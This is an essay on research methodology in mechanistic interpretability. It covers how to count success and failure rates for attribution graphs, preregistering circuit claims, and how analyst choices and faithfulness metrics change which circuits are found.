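The best-known success rate comes from Anthropic's work on attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. To make one, researchers replace the model's MLPs with a more readable approximation, keep its attention patterns fixed, remove the weaker connections, and then group related features by hand. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and reported "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They said the figure was hard to quantify precisely, called their published cases a biased sample, and warned that even the successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

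Few teams disclose this much, but the figure is hard to use. A quarter might mean 10 prompts out of 40 or 100 out of 400, and "satisfying" was the team's own judgement. The team presumably tried prompts it expected to be interesting, so the rate on ordinary text could be higher or lower.

One of the case studies also shows why the type of failure matters. The researchers found features for planned rhyming words in about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model had not planned ahead in the other half, which would be a discovery about the model, or the method had missed the features, which would be a defect in the tool.

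Anthropic does not appear to have published a newer figure. Later in 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reviewed the method's progress. They reported that people had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs on the public website Neuronpedia. In "many cases", they said, the approximation missed too much of the computation for researchers to trace the important circuits. Without knowing how many, a reader can't calculate a failure rate.

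Two papers from 2026 give firmer counts. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to do the grouping that researchers normally do by hand. They tested it on 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the model under study, Gemma-2-2B, should first work out "Texas". Their system found the intermediate step in 97. The researchers checked the three misses and found that the system had overlooked features for that step in two, while the third graph contained none. The reporting is clear, but the 97% applies to a kind of question that earlier teams had already explained. On arithmetic, the system's labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

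The same team also made graphs for 1,000 snippets of ordinary text from Wikipedia, had a language model rate how interesting they were, read ten of them and judged two to be interesting. Nobody checked whether the other graphs were accurate, and they may have been accurate but dull, so this result is not a success rate of 0.2%.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, started with 926 mistakes that small models made on four standard benchmarks, a set they had not chosen for its neatness. Their method, relevance propagation, takes the difference between the logits of a wrong token and a better one, then works backwards through the layers to divide that difference among the input tokens and internal states. A mistake was usable only if the team could find the first wrong token and a replacement that put the model back on course, and if the model preferred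 the wrong token by a clear margin.

| Benchmark | Mistakes collected | Share usable |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 265 | 20.8% |
| Long tasks for AI agents (GAIA2) | 300 | 17.0% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 91 | 40.7% |
| Writing code (EvalPlus) | 270 | 19.6% |

Altogether, about 196 of the 926 mistakes (21%) were usable. Tan and colleagues sorted these by whether the cause was visible in the input, visible only in a graph of the internal states, or not visible in either. On three of the benchmarks, the input alone showed the cause in most cases. In mathematics, which had the largest usable share, a substantial fraction stayed unexplained. For example, one model continued "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4" with a 0 instead of a 1, and the method couldn't show why.

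The method would have looked successful on three of the four benchmarks if the paper had reported only the results for usable cases. The paper also reports the first count, which shows that the method could have explained at most about a fifth of all the mistakes.

### How to count

A team that wants to publish a failure rate can follow a short procedure.

1. Define the population, such as all the tasks in a named benchmark, and write down any exclusions.
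2. Draw a random sample from it. For a claim about behaviours, the team has to sample behaviours, because a hundred prompts from one template are still only one behaviour.
3. Decide what will count as success before the first attempt. This could be a minimum faithfulness score, with agreement on the model's right and wrong answers reported separately, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. A time limit for each attempt also helps, since almost anything might yield to another month's work.
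4. Log every attempt, including those that someone abandoned after an hour.
5. Report the failures by type.

Suppose a team draws 20 behaviours at random and records these invented results:

| Outcome | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| The explanation met the standard | 5 |
| The circuit matched the model's average but missed its errors | 6 |
| Hundreds of components each contributed a little | 4 |
| The team could not write suitable pairs of prompts | 3 |
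| The model could not do the task reliably | 2 |

The success rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%. The last two rows arguably do not test the method's explanations, and excluding them raises the rate to 5 out of 15, or 33%. Because the team has listed its failures by type, readers can choose the denominator that suits their question.

With only 20 behaviours, luck matters a lot. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show how much. It contains every true rate that is reasonably compatible with the observed one. If p is the observed rate, n the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

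(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For p = 0.25 and n = 20 this is (0.346 ± 0.213) / 1.192, or about 11% to 47%. So the team can say that its method probably fails on more than half of this population, but not whether it works on one behaviour in eight or nearly one in two. With 25 successes in 100, the interval would narrow to about 18% to 34%. Even no successes in 20 would be informative, since the interval would be 0% to 16%.

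The interval accounts only for sampling error. If a stricter judge rejected two of the five successes, the rate would drop to 15% and the interval would become about 5% to 36%.

Now suppose that a different team publishes three successful circuits and doesn't say how it chose them. Putting 3 out of 3 into the formula gives an interval from 44% to 100%, but this interval is meaningless because the formula assumes that the attempts were a random sample and that any failures were counted. A team that keeps going until it has three successes will report three whether it made 3 attempts or 60. Its paper would look the same if the true success rate were 90% or 5%, so the three cases can serve as existence proofs but can't help a reader choose between those rates.

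Teams don't count failures partly because annotating attribution graphs by hand is slow. One graph can take one to two hours, so 20 would take a researcher up to a week, and a behaviour may need several graphs. Patel and colleagues put the cost of their automated version at roughly 5 to 60 cents per graph, depending on its size. Somebody still has to check the results, but a team can now attempt a large random sample without spending months on it.

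### When there is no population

Researchers trying out a new tool may object that they have nothing to sample from, because nobody has a list of all the behaviours of a language model. People also often can't say what a good explanation would look like until they have seen a few. Lindsey and colleagues defend their case studies on similar grounds. They describe interpretability as a field still looking for the right concepts, and argue that qualitative investigations are the best way to judge a method, just as a microscope's usefulness depends on the discoveries it makes possible.

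The Wikipedia experiment suggests that researchers will make discoveries faster by picking promising prompts than by sampling at random. At one to two hours per graph, annotating all 1,000 by hand would have taken at least 1,000 hours, and the researchers ended up with two graphs that interested them.

A team can count its attempts without defining a population. It could write, "We tried 60 prompts that looked promising, and 15 gave an explanation we believed," and attach the list. The 25% would describe only those 60 prompts and would not support an interval for models in general. Readers would still learn how much searching lay behind the published cases, and a log with one line per prompt would take little time to keep. Asking for a sample becomes reasonable later, when researchers start to claim that a method works for some class of behaviours, because they have then named a population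 themselves.

Reporting success rates would also create a new incentive. If reviewers began to reward high rates, teams could raise theirs by choosing easier populations, and a 97% success rate on questions about capitals would look better than success on a quarter of a varied set of prompts. Readers can compare two methods only if both teams used the same population and the same definition of success. A shared list of behaviours would make the rates harder to game, especially if the people who compiled it were not developing the methods.

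## Committing to a claim before the analysis

Readers can use a log of attempts to judge how often a team failed, but only if the team defined failure beforehand. Otherwise someone can loosen the standard after a disappointing result and record a success. The usual safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers make a dated record of their hypotheses, planned analysis and decision thresholds before they see the results.

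### Ten chances to pass

Suppose a circuit is wrong, and a wrong circuit has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck. A team that runs the test once will be fooled one time in ten. If it tries ten independent settings and reports the best, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or 65%.

Real settings are not independent, because a circuit that does well with one kind of average ablation will probably do well with another. The true figure therefore usually lies between 10% and 65%. But ten settings is a modest number, since three kinds of ablation, two measures and four cut-offs already make 24 combinations.

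Trying several tests and reporting only one that passed can greatly mislead readers. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidate circuits are right and always pass, while each wrong one has a 10% chance of passing any given test. With one test per circuit, about 8 of the 80 wrong ones pass, so 71% of the passing circuits are right. With ten independent tests per circuit, about 52 wrong ones pass at least one, and the share falls to 28%, even though every published circuit comes with a test it passed.

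A team can correct for ten tries by making each test stricter. If a wrong circuit had only a 1% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing at least one would return to about 10%. But this works only if the team knows how many tries it made, and people rarely count the settings they gave up on. A researcher who stops at the first good result may sincerely believe that the earlier settings were mistakes.

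### What to write down

Leavitt and Morcos argued in 2020 that a shortage of specific, falsifiable hypotheses was the main thing holding interpretability back. They wanted researchers to state what they would expect to see if a hypothesis was right and if it was wrong. Their main example of the problem is the saliency map. Many saliency methods produced almost the same map after researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, so the map could hardly have been explaining what the network had learned. Researchers who had first asked what a failed map would look like might have run that check much earlier.

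*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that circuit research does better by this standard because researchers intervene on the model and can see a prediction fail. The paper still finds many circuit claims hard to refute. The same intervention may work on one sentence and not on a similar one, or several features may appear to control the same behaviour, and researchers often have no agreed criterion for deciding when an explanation has failed.

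A plan has to include that criterion. The table shows such a plan for a hypothetical study of how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects.

| Part of the plan | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Target behaviour | After "The keys to the cabinet", the model scores "are" above "is" |
| Predicted mechanism | Three named attention heads tell the last position whether the subject is plural |
| Intervention | Patch the outputs of those heads with signals from "The key to the cabinet" |
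| Threshold | Over 500 new sentences, the 95% interval for the average fall in the logit difference lies wholly above 60% |
| Refuting result | The interval lies wholly below 60%, or three random heads from the same layers cause as large a fall |
| Exclusions | Drop pairs of sentences that differ in length; keep sentences the model gets wrong and report them separately |
| Deviations | Log every change with its date, the reason, and whether anyone had seen results by then |

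The plan should state that an interval straddling 60% is inconclusive. Otherwise the team will be tempted to call 58% a success with a small shortfall. The plan should also define the exclusions, because a team that may drop "unsuitable" sentences later can drop the ones its circuit handles badly.

The team would have found its three heads by exploring, perhaps by patching every head in the model on a first batch of sentences. Exploratory work like this needs no plan. But the team can't use the same sentences to confirm the finding, because it chose those heads for doing well on them. Confirmatory work starts when the team fixes its plan and moves to new data. Testing on new sentences from the same template can reveal heads that did well on the first batch by luck, but it won't reveal a flaw in the template itself.

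### Numerical bars for a small transformer

Preregistration is still unusual in interpretability, but three papers from 2026 describe trying it. Each has a single author, and some of their commitments are easier to check than others.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical "bars" for a complete explanation of a tiny transformer. McCann, an independent researcher, had trained the 104,448-parameter model to read sequences of three kinds of brackets and report how deeply they were nested and whether they were still valid. Each bar compares the model with a specification, a full description of what its parts do. McCann then applied the bars to four more models, which had the same input and output weights as the first but had learned the rest of their weights from different random starting points.

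| What the bar measures | Threshold | Original model | Four other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in output probabilities (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | Three passed, one missed |
| Largest mismatch in the weights | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.264 to 0.298 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured patching effects | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured ablation effects | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | Same measurement as above |

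The three passes for the original model are uninformative, as McCann acknowledges. The first plan was to write the specification by hand and predict each component's effect with attribution patching, a quick gradient-based estimate. Those estimates were useless on the trained models, where their correlation with the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. McCann switched to integrated gradients, a method whose answer must equal the measured effect apart from small numerical errors. The specification also became the trained model itself with labels on its parts, so the model was compared with itself and could hardly fail.

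The remaining bar, on outputs, was what McCann reports as a near miss, at 1.74 times the threshold. For the original model, this bar measures the distance from the correct answers, so a wrong account of how the model finds them would have scored the same. Therefore, none of the four bars tested the explanation of the original model's mechanism.

The bars were a stronger test on the other models, which could fail them and mostly did. Those failures led McCann to the paper's main idea, that separately trained models represent much the same things in coordinates rotated relative to one another. In nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small public language model, an SAE trained on one copy worked badly on the others until McCann applied a rotation. This result began as exploration, and the paper gives no threshold fixed in advance for it. The paper also doesn't list which of the four bars Pythia-70m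 passed or failed. McCann repeated one of the comparisons on Pythia-70m and got a correlation of 0.98, which would have missed the bar of 0.99.

Readers have to take the order of events largely on trust. McCann says that an earlier "position piece" contained the plan, but names no registry and gives no date. The result narrowly missed the threshold, which is mild evidence of honesty, since someone choosing the threshold afterwards could have set it at 0.0002. The record of changes is less reassuring. McCann calls a change in how the models were trained the only deviation from the plan, but the paper elsewhere describes changes to the specification, the prediction method and the number of test samples. Recording every change in a single log would have made them easier to see.

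### A prediction that came out backwards

Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, made a commitment that readers can examine more closely. Richards, also an independent researcher, studied holonomy in Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. Holonomy is how far a pair of reference directions has turned after being carried around a small loop in activation space. Dividing the turn by the loop's area measures how curved the space is there.

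The prediction was that meaningful directions would show more of this curvature. Richards took 390 passages from Wikipedia and, at each one, drew loops in a plane defined by two SAE features that were active on that text. Richards compared these with loops in a plane defined by one active and one inactive feature. An effect would count only if it reached 25%, and Richards chose the number of passages to give a 90% chance of detecting an effect that size. The plan also set out four possible verdicts: the 95% interval was above the threshold, below it or on both sides of it, or a fair comparison was impossible.

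The planes with two active features had about a quarter less holonomy, with an interval from 14% to 36% less. A second prediction, about the size of the activations, also failed. A third could not be tested because the random planes it needed were too different from the others to match. Without a plan, a researcher with the first result could easily have written a paper claiming that meaningful directions are unusually flat, and presented that as the original hypothesis.

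Richards treats the cause of the difference as unknown. The active pairs were also the strongest available, so strength could explain the difference as well as meaning does. A check made after the main analysis found that stretching and shearing of the reference directions accounted for about 40% of the variation in the gap, so the measure may not capture pure rotation. Following the plan settled which way the result went, but not whether holonomy was the right thing to measure.

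The public repository holds the original plan, a revised version, the measurements and the history of changes. Richards revised the plan once, after noticing that a preliminary estimate came from the wrong place in the model, and used only reserved pilot passages to correct it. These records don't prove that the plan came before the measurements, because authors can set the dates in a version history themselves and the archived copy cited in the paper contains both the plan and the measurements. Depositing the plan alone with an outside registry before the experiment would have provided that proof.

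### Rules left unedited

The third study is about automated scoring, in which a language model reads an explanation of an SAE feature and tries to tell where the feature is active. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, showed that common test data give the answer away. In snippets stored on the website Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small, 91.3% of the active examples had their peak on the middle token. A rule that only checked whether the middle token was marked scored 0.979 for balanced accuracy, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations. (Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code.)

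Chen wrote a rule for judging the natural conclusion that published rankings of features are wrong before testing it. The rankings would count as harmed if scores on the flawed snippets correlated more strongly with the layout of the snippets than with scores on clean text. For the one scorer tested, the correlation was 0.51 with the layout and 0.73 with the clean scores. The verdict, in wording fixed beforehand, was "geometry confound present, ranking harm not shown".

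Chen added outcomes to the plan without changing its rules, and lists the deviations and the analyses that weren't planned. The list includes a planned comparison with a current language model that Chen didn't run. In an ordinary paper, readers would never learn of such an omission. Another part of the study started with an inconclusive pilot on 40 neurons. Chen then wrote the decision rule, extended the test to 400 neurons, and reported the result with and without the first 40, so readers can see that looking at those neurons early made little difference.

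Despite this care, the test for harm was not sensitive. Chen later tried the rule on invented rankings that mixed the layout with the clean scores, and it did not detect harm until the layout had a weight of about 60%, so it could have missed a milder distortion. For now, readers also have only Chen's account of the plan, because the file will be released with the code when the paper is published.

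### Evidence from psychology

Three papers are too few to show whether preregistration changes what a field publishes. Psychologists have more experience with it, and with a stronger version called the registered report. A journal reviews the question and method first and, if the reviewers approve, promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan. The idea is older than the recent worries about replication. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) traces it to a parapsychology journal that tried a prototype in the mid-1970s, and reports circumstantial evidence that the prototype reduced questionable practices there.

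*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports. That hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Nobody assigned studies to the two formats at random, so the gap of 52 percentage points may reflect more than bias in ordinary papers. Scheel and colleagues consider several explanations and think it plausible that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both. Authors may also choose registered reports to test ideas they doubt or to repeat experiments they distrust. If so, more of their hypotheses would fail even if publication were perfectly fair. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap each cause explains.

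Other comparisons found smaller gaps. *Preregistration in practice* describes two that grouped registered reports with studies whose authors had only filed a plan. In one, 64% of the preregistered studies had positive results, compared with 79% of the others. In the second, the figures were 48% and 66%. The gaps may be smaller because a filed plan doesn't stop a journal from rejecting a null result or an author from abandoning it. But the samples and definitions also differed, so the numbers don't isolate the benefit of early review.

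### The NeurIPS workshops

Machine-learning researchers have tried something close to registered reports. *The pre-registration experiment* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2020), written for a NeurIPS workshop in December 2020, proposed an alternative to a system in which researchers mainly try to beat the best existing score. Authors submitted a paper without results, and reviewers judged the argument and the design of the experiments. According to *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, authors could run the experiments after the workshop and submit a second paper with the results to a proceedings series, where negative results were welcome.

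PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020) lists 23 papers from the first workshop. Their topics range from video generation to teaching quantum-assisted programs to play Atari games, and judging by their titles, none is about circuits. The organisers called this pilot a success and ran a second workshop in December 2021, which also produced a volume of proceedings. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, in *The pre-registration workshop*, mention requests to repeat the event and list a panel on the experiences of the first year's authors.

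The workshops showed that machine-learning researchers will submit plans and that reviewers can judge them. It is harder to say whether more negative results came out. The 2021 opening talk summarised positive and negative results from earlier papers, but the abstract in NeurIPS's *Opening remarks* (2021) contains no figures. Unlike a true registered report, the format also let authors drop out if their idea failed, because submitting the second paper was optional. A count of the negative papers in the volumes would miss those authors unless someone compared the volumes with the full list of accepted proposals.

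### Running the experiment first

Preregistration works in psychology partly because experiments are expensive. Few people can secretly test 500 volunteers and then write a plan that predicts their answers. In interpretability, the model is often a free download, and experiments can be quick. McCann needed 35 seconds on a consumer graphics card to compare predicted and measured effects in Pythia-70m. A researcher could try fifty versions of such an experiment in an afternoon and register the best one that evening. The registry's date would be genuine, but the plan would be worthless because it was written after the results were known.

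The problem need not involve deceit. Someone who has worked with GPT-2 small for a year has seen so much of its behaviour that no test on it is really blind. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* acknowledges a similar limit in machine learning, where a plan can't guarantee that researchers will stay away from the test data, although deciding in advance how to build the test set may help them catch their own mistakes.

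A better answer is to test on something the researcher could not have seen. Another person can write the test sentences after the team has filed its plan. If the claim covers more than one network, the team can commit to testing it on a held-out model, such as an unreleased one or new copies that someone else trains later from different random seeds. Small models can be trained quickly, and McCann trained five in about six hours. The test can be hard to pass. McCann's predictions matched the original model almost perfectly but reached a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.69 on the others.

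The team has to state in its plan what a failure on a new model would mean. The explanation may have been wrong from the start, or it may have been right about the first network but not the second, which does the task differently. A team that claims only to explain GPT-2 small should test its explanation on new sentences in GPT-2 small. A team that claims to explain how small language models handle a task should accept that a failure on a separately trained copy counts against its claim. That team also has to register a procedure for finding the relevant head in the copy, because it can't predict "head 4 in layer 9" when the same function appears in different heads in separately trained models.

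Registered reports instead reduce the motive to run experiments before submitting the plan. An author could still do so in secret, but would gain less because the journal will publish a failure too. Reviewers may also ask for a different ablation or a harder set of prompts, and the secret results would then not cover the revised plan.

### Discovery and low bars

Many researchers object that discoveries can't be planned. The team found the Backup Name Movers in the IOI circuit by accident, so nobody could have preregistered them, and McCann's rotation came from following up a failure. If reviewers demanded a plan for every experiment, the field would lose results like these, or researchers would write their plans after the fact.

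This is a good argument against preregistering everything, and Leavitt and Morcos don't ask for that. They treat intuition as the source of hypotheses, and accept that a visualisation may suggest an idea that researchers then test by another method. A paper can report weeks of free exploration followed by a single day-long test that was fixed in advance. An existence proof may need only a careful second look at the case, as long as the researchers say how many settings they tried before finding it.

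There is also some evidence that planning does not make research dull. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics in psychology and neuroscience. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and found no difference in novelty or creativity. This is reassuring, but psychology and neuroscience have well-established kinds of experiment, while interpretability researchers are often still working out what to measure.

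Thresholds cause a different problem, because a team can choose one it is sure to pass. Many wrong circuits might reach a faithfulness score of 0.5, for example. A team can avoid this by checking how wrong explanations score before it chooses the threshold. A plan that relied on a faithfulness threshold, however high, could not have distinguished the IOI circuit from its simpler rival. McCann tested the thresholds on a decoy, a copy of the model with a deliberately damaged output for depth, and it scored almost a thousand times worse on the first one. A decoy with the right outputs but the wrong mechanism would have been a harder test, and closer to what readers of a circuit paper want to know.

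A threshold can also be too strict. Under Chen's rule, only a very strong distortion counted as harm, which made it easy to conclude that there was none. Before freezing the plan, teams can check whether a threshold is too strict or too lenient by running the rule on invented data where they know the answer. Reviewers of a registered report can ask for this test while the team can still change the threshold.

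Even a well-chosen plan commits the team to one way of doing the analysis. If the circuit passes with mean ablation and a cut-off of 2%, readers know that nobody picked those settings to suit the result, but they don't know whether zero ablation or a cut-off of 1% would have given a different circuit. To find out, a team has to preregister a grid of analyses and report all the results.

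## Testing whether the circuit depends on the analyst's choices

Readers can reasonably attribute a circuit to the model if it stays much the same across a grid of defensible settings. If it changes, part of the neat explanation came from the analyst. A team can check this by first varying the settings, then testing whether its score distinguishes better circuits from worse ones, and finally repeating the analysis on a network with random weights to see whether it still produces an explanation.

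### Re-scoring a published circuit

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the published IOI circuit, changing only how they measured its faithfulness. The circuit's discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Under other reasonable methods, the score could exceed 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, or fall below 0%, meaning it favoured the wrong name.

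| Change to the original scoring method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate single connections (edges) instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Replace signals with ones from another prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Take the average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Work out a percentage for each prompt, then average the percentages | Much higher |

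The last change, computing percentages before averaging instead of after, can greatly alter the score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75 out of 2.05, or 85%. Computing the percentages first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%, so prompts where the model's logit difference is near zero can dominate the result. In the IOI data, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but was far off on many individual prompts.

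Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. The first row of the table gives the result of the test that best fits their description, which ablates connections at the token positions they specified. The median score was well above 100%, which is awkward for the original account.

Some of this sensitivity is legitimate, because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer that computes what share of the characters so far are x's. Its weights come from a short program, so its correct circuit should be beyond dispute. One connection in it carries only the position of each token. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit has to include the connection. Replacing the signal with one from another prompt preserves the information, because positions are the same in every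 prompt, so the circuit can leave the connection out. Three automatic search methods had appeared to miss part of the correct circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once the search and the reference circuit used the same kind of ablation.

Two teams can therefore publish different IOI circuits and both be right. Mean ablation tests how the model chooses between names once it is going to output a name, while zero ablation also tests how it decides to output a name at all. If a team states which question it is studying, getting a different circuit with the other ablation is not a problem for its result. This defence does not cover every row of the table, however. The order of averaging, for example, does not seem to correspond to any question about GPT-2 small.

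### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) let the analyst's settings affect which circuit was found as well as how it scored. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, and circuits are an obvious thing to include. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file the same explanation.

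Using GPT-2 small and the IOI task, Mahale preregistered a grid of seven analysis choices, took every option from a published implementation, and ran all the valid combinations.

| Choice | Options | Pairs that disagree when this choice is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective guiding the search | 7 | 70.2% |
| Cut-off for accepting a circuit | 3 | 70.7% |
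| Source of the replacement signals | 4 | 70.9% |
| Version of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

The full grid had 18,480 specifications (complete sets of choices). One of the seven search objectives crashed every time on the software's own standard example, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these (52.3%), no circuit met the cut-off. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit. A fixed program summarised each circuit in a short statement of whether the behaviour was mainly in the early, middle or late layers and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed.

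Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two specifications drawn at random give different statements. If N is the number of specifications and n is the number that gave a particular statement, then

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where the sum runs over all the statements. If six analyses out of ten point to early layers and four to late ones, F is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 53%.

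In the real grid, F was 73.2%. The most common statement, a distributed circuit in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the specifications. The second most common, a sparse circuit in the late layers, came from 28.5%. An analyst could have published either one with a defensible method section. Mahale suggests that a company should file an explanation only if at least 80% of defensible analyses agree on it. No version of the statement reached that level, and the vaguest version, which had only two possible values, reached 73%.

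The circuits themselves also had little in common. Jaccard overlap is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The median overlap across all pairs of circuits in the study was about 4%. Two circuits of 200 edges each have that overlap if they share 15 of their 385 distinct edges. Two random circuits of that size would overlap by about 0.3%.

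### How much of the disagreement is about size

The median Jaccard overlap of 4% is partly due to differences in circuit size. Any two circuits of very different sizes have low Jaccard overlap. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one overlaps with it by only 0.1%, although the two do not conflict. The circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, and about a third of the surviving ones had 10 edges while more than a quarter had 10,000.

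Size also affects the flip rate, since the statement mentions it. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate fell to 27%, a much bigger drop than fixing any single choice in the grid achieved. The 27% is an average across sizes. Circuits of 5,000 edges or more never disagreed, while those of 2,000 or fewer disagreed in 34% to 58% of pairs, depending on their size.

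Mahale also compared the discovered circuits with random sets of edges of the same size. With size fixed, the discovered circuits had a flip rate of 27% and the random sets 42%. The difference is clearest for circuits of up to 200 edges, where discovered circuits disagreed in 34% to 58% of pairs and random sets in 64% to 73%. The search methods are therefore finding something about the model. With all sizes pooled, the random sets looked more stable than the discovered circuits, with a flip rate of 67.7%, but only because a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches every component in the model and so always gets the same statement.

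The different circuits were not interchangeable. If they were descriptions of one mechanism, they should have succeeded and failed on the same prompts. Their results matched on 60% of prompts, but their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.015.

However, accuracy also rose with size, from about 51% to 95%, so the smallest circuits picked the right name about as often as chance. No careful team would publish such a circuit, and two bad circuits can easily disagree without casting doubt on a good one. Mahale's grid measures how much defensible settings can change the answer if an analyst accepts whatever passes the cut-off. A grid that also required a minimum accuracy, fixed beforehand, would be more relevant to readers of published papers, and its flip rate might be lower.

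The discarded specifications create a similar uncertainty. Comprehensiveness lost 0.3% of its specifications while the other three metrics lost between 63% and 78%, so it accounts for 52% of the surviving circuits instead of the planned 25%. Mahale reported the imbalance but did not adjust for it. The study also covers only one model and one task. As of August 2026, a preregistered repeat on Pythia-160m had not yet been run, so it was unknown whether the flip rate would be higher or lower in larger or newer models.

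A team with less time can run a much smaller grid of 12 analyses, using three ablations, two metrics and two cut-offs. The table suggests that the team should vary the metric first, and it should compare circuits of equal size.

### Stable across seeds

Many papers only repeat an analysis with several random seeds, which does catch some problems. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) examined a popular family of search methods and traced their instability to three steps that any search for a small circuit must take: estimating how much each component matters on each prompt, combining the estimates over a limited set of prompts, and applying a cut-off. The importance of a component varied between prompts even when the researchers calculated it exactly, though the exact calculation was feasible only for GPT-2 small on two tasks. They also counted all edges equally,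 so the important edges could be stable even if the less important ones change. Mahale's overlap figures have the same limitation.

This kind of instability can be fixed, at least in some models. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method designed to find the same circuit after small changes to the dataset. The researchers ran it 40 times with different seeds on each of 100 image classes. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 97%, and even in the ten least stable classes, every pair overlapped by more than 95%.

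Stability across seeds does little to guarantee that a circuit is independent of the analyst's choices. In Mahale's grid, two analyses with the same seed still disagreed 73.1% of the time, because all their other settings could differ. A circuit can stay the same across 40 runs with different seeds and still change when the analyst switches to another ablation method.

### Does a higher score mean a better circuit?

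A team that has varied its settings will have several circuits, and the natural thing is to keep the most faithful. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this works. They ran four automatic search methods on four tasks, including IOI, and compared circuits that came from the same method and had exactly the same size. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts. On 100 others, they measured how often its answers matched those of the intact model. (For a task about later years, they counted valid answers instead.)

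The table gives the share of pairs in which the circuit with the worse behaviour had the higher faithfulness score. A team that chose at random would pick the worse circuit about half the time.

| Search method | Signals from other prompts | Average signals | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |

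With signals from other prompts, the worse circuit scored as more faithful in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Most of these mistakes were small. On average, the worse circuit matched the model on only 1 to 2 percentage points fewer prompts, or about one or two of the 100 test prompts, so some of the reversals are probably noise. The two measures can also disagree without either being wrong, because faithfulness here compares all the output probabilities, while the behavioural test checks only the final answer.

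To rule out quirks of the search methods, Geng and colleagues took published circuits and swapped some of their components for others, keeping the size the same. On the task about years, zero ablation scored the worse circuit higher in 53.4% of pairs, which is slightly worse than chance. Choosing the higher-scoring circuit lost an average of 25.5 percentage points. Using several metrics reduces the risk but does not remove it. Among the circuits from the search methods, three different faithfulness metrics all scored the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, or 8%.

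This happens partly because the components inside the circuit still receive the replaced signals as input during ablation. For example, a head may copy a name correctly as long as another head, outside the circuit, keeps its input within the usual range. Once researchers replace the second head's signal, the first head receives input it would never get in the intact model, and it may fail. A rival circuit of the same size may score higher only because it happens to tolerate the replaced signals better. Geng and colleagues call the change in conditions caused by ablation "context distortion".

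They tested this explanation on 100 pairs in which faithfulness had clearly favoured the worse circuit on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged and restored some of the signals outside them to their values in the intact model. In 96 pairs, restoring a chosen set of signals put the better circuit ahead, including on prompts they had not used in the search. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough. The check on new prompts matters because the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair. They warn that the restored signals may supply information the circuit could not have computed itself, so they offer the procedure as a diagnosis and not as a better score.

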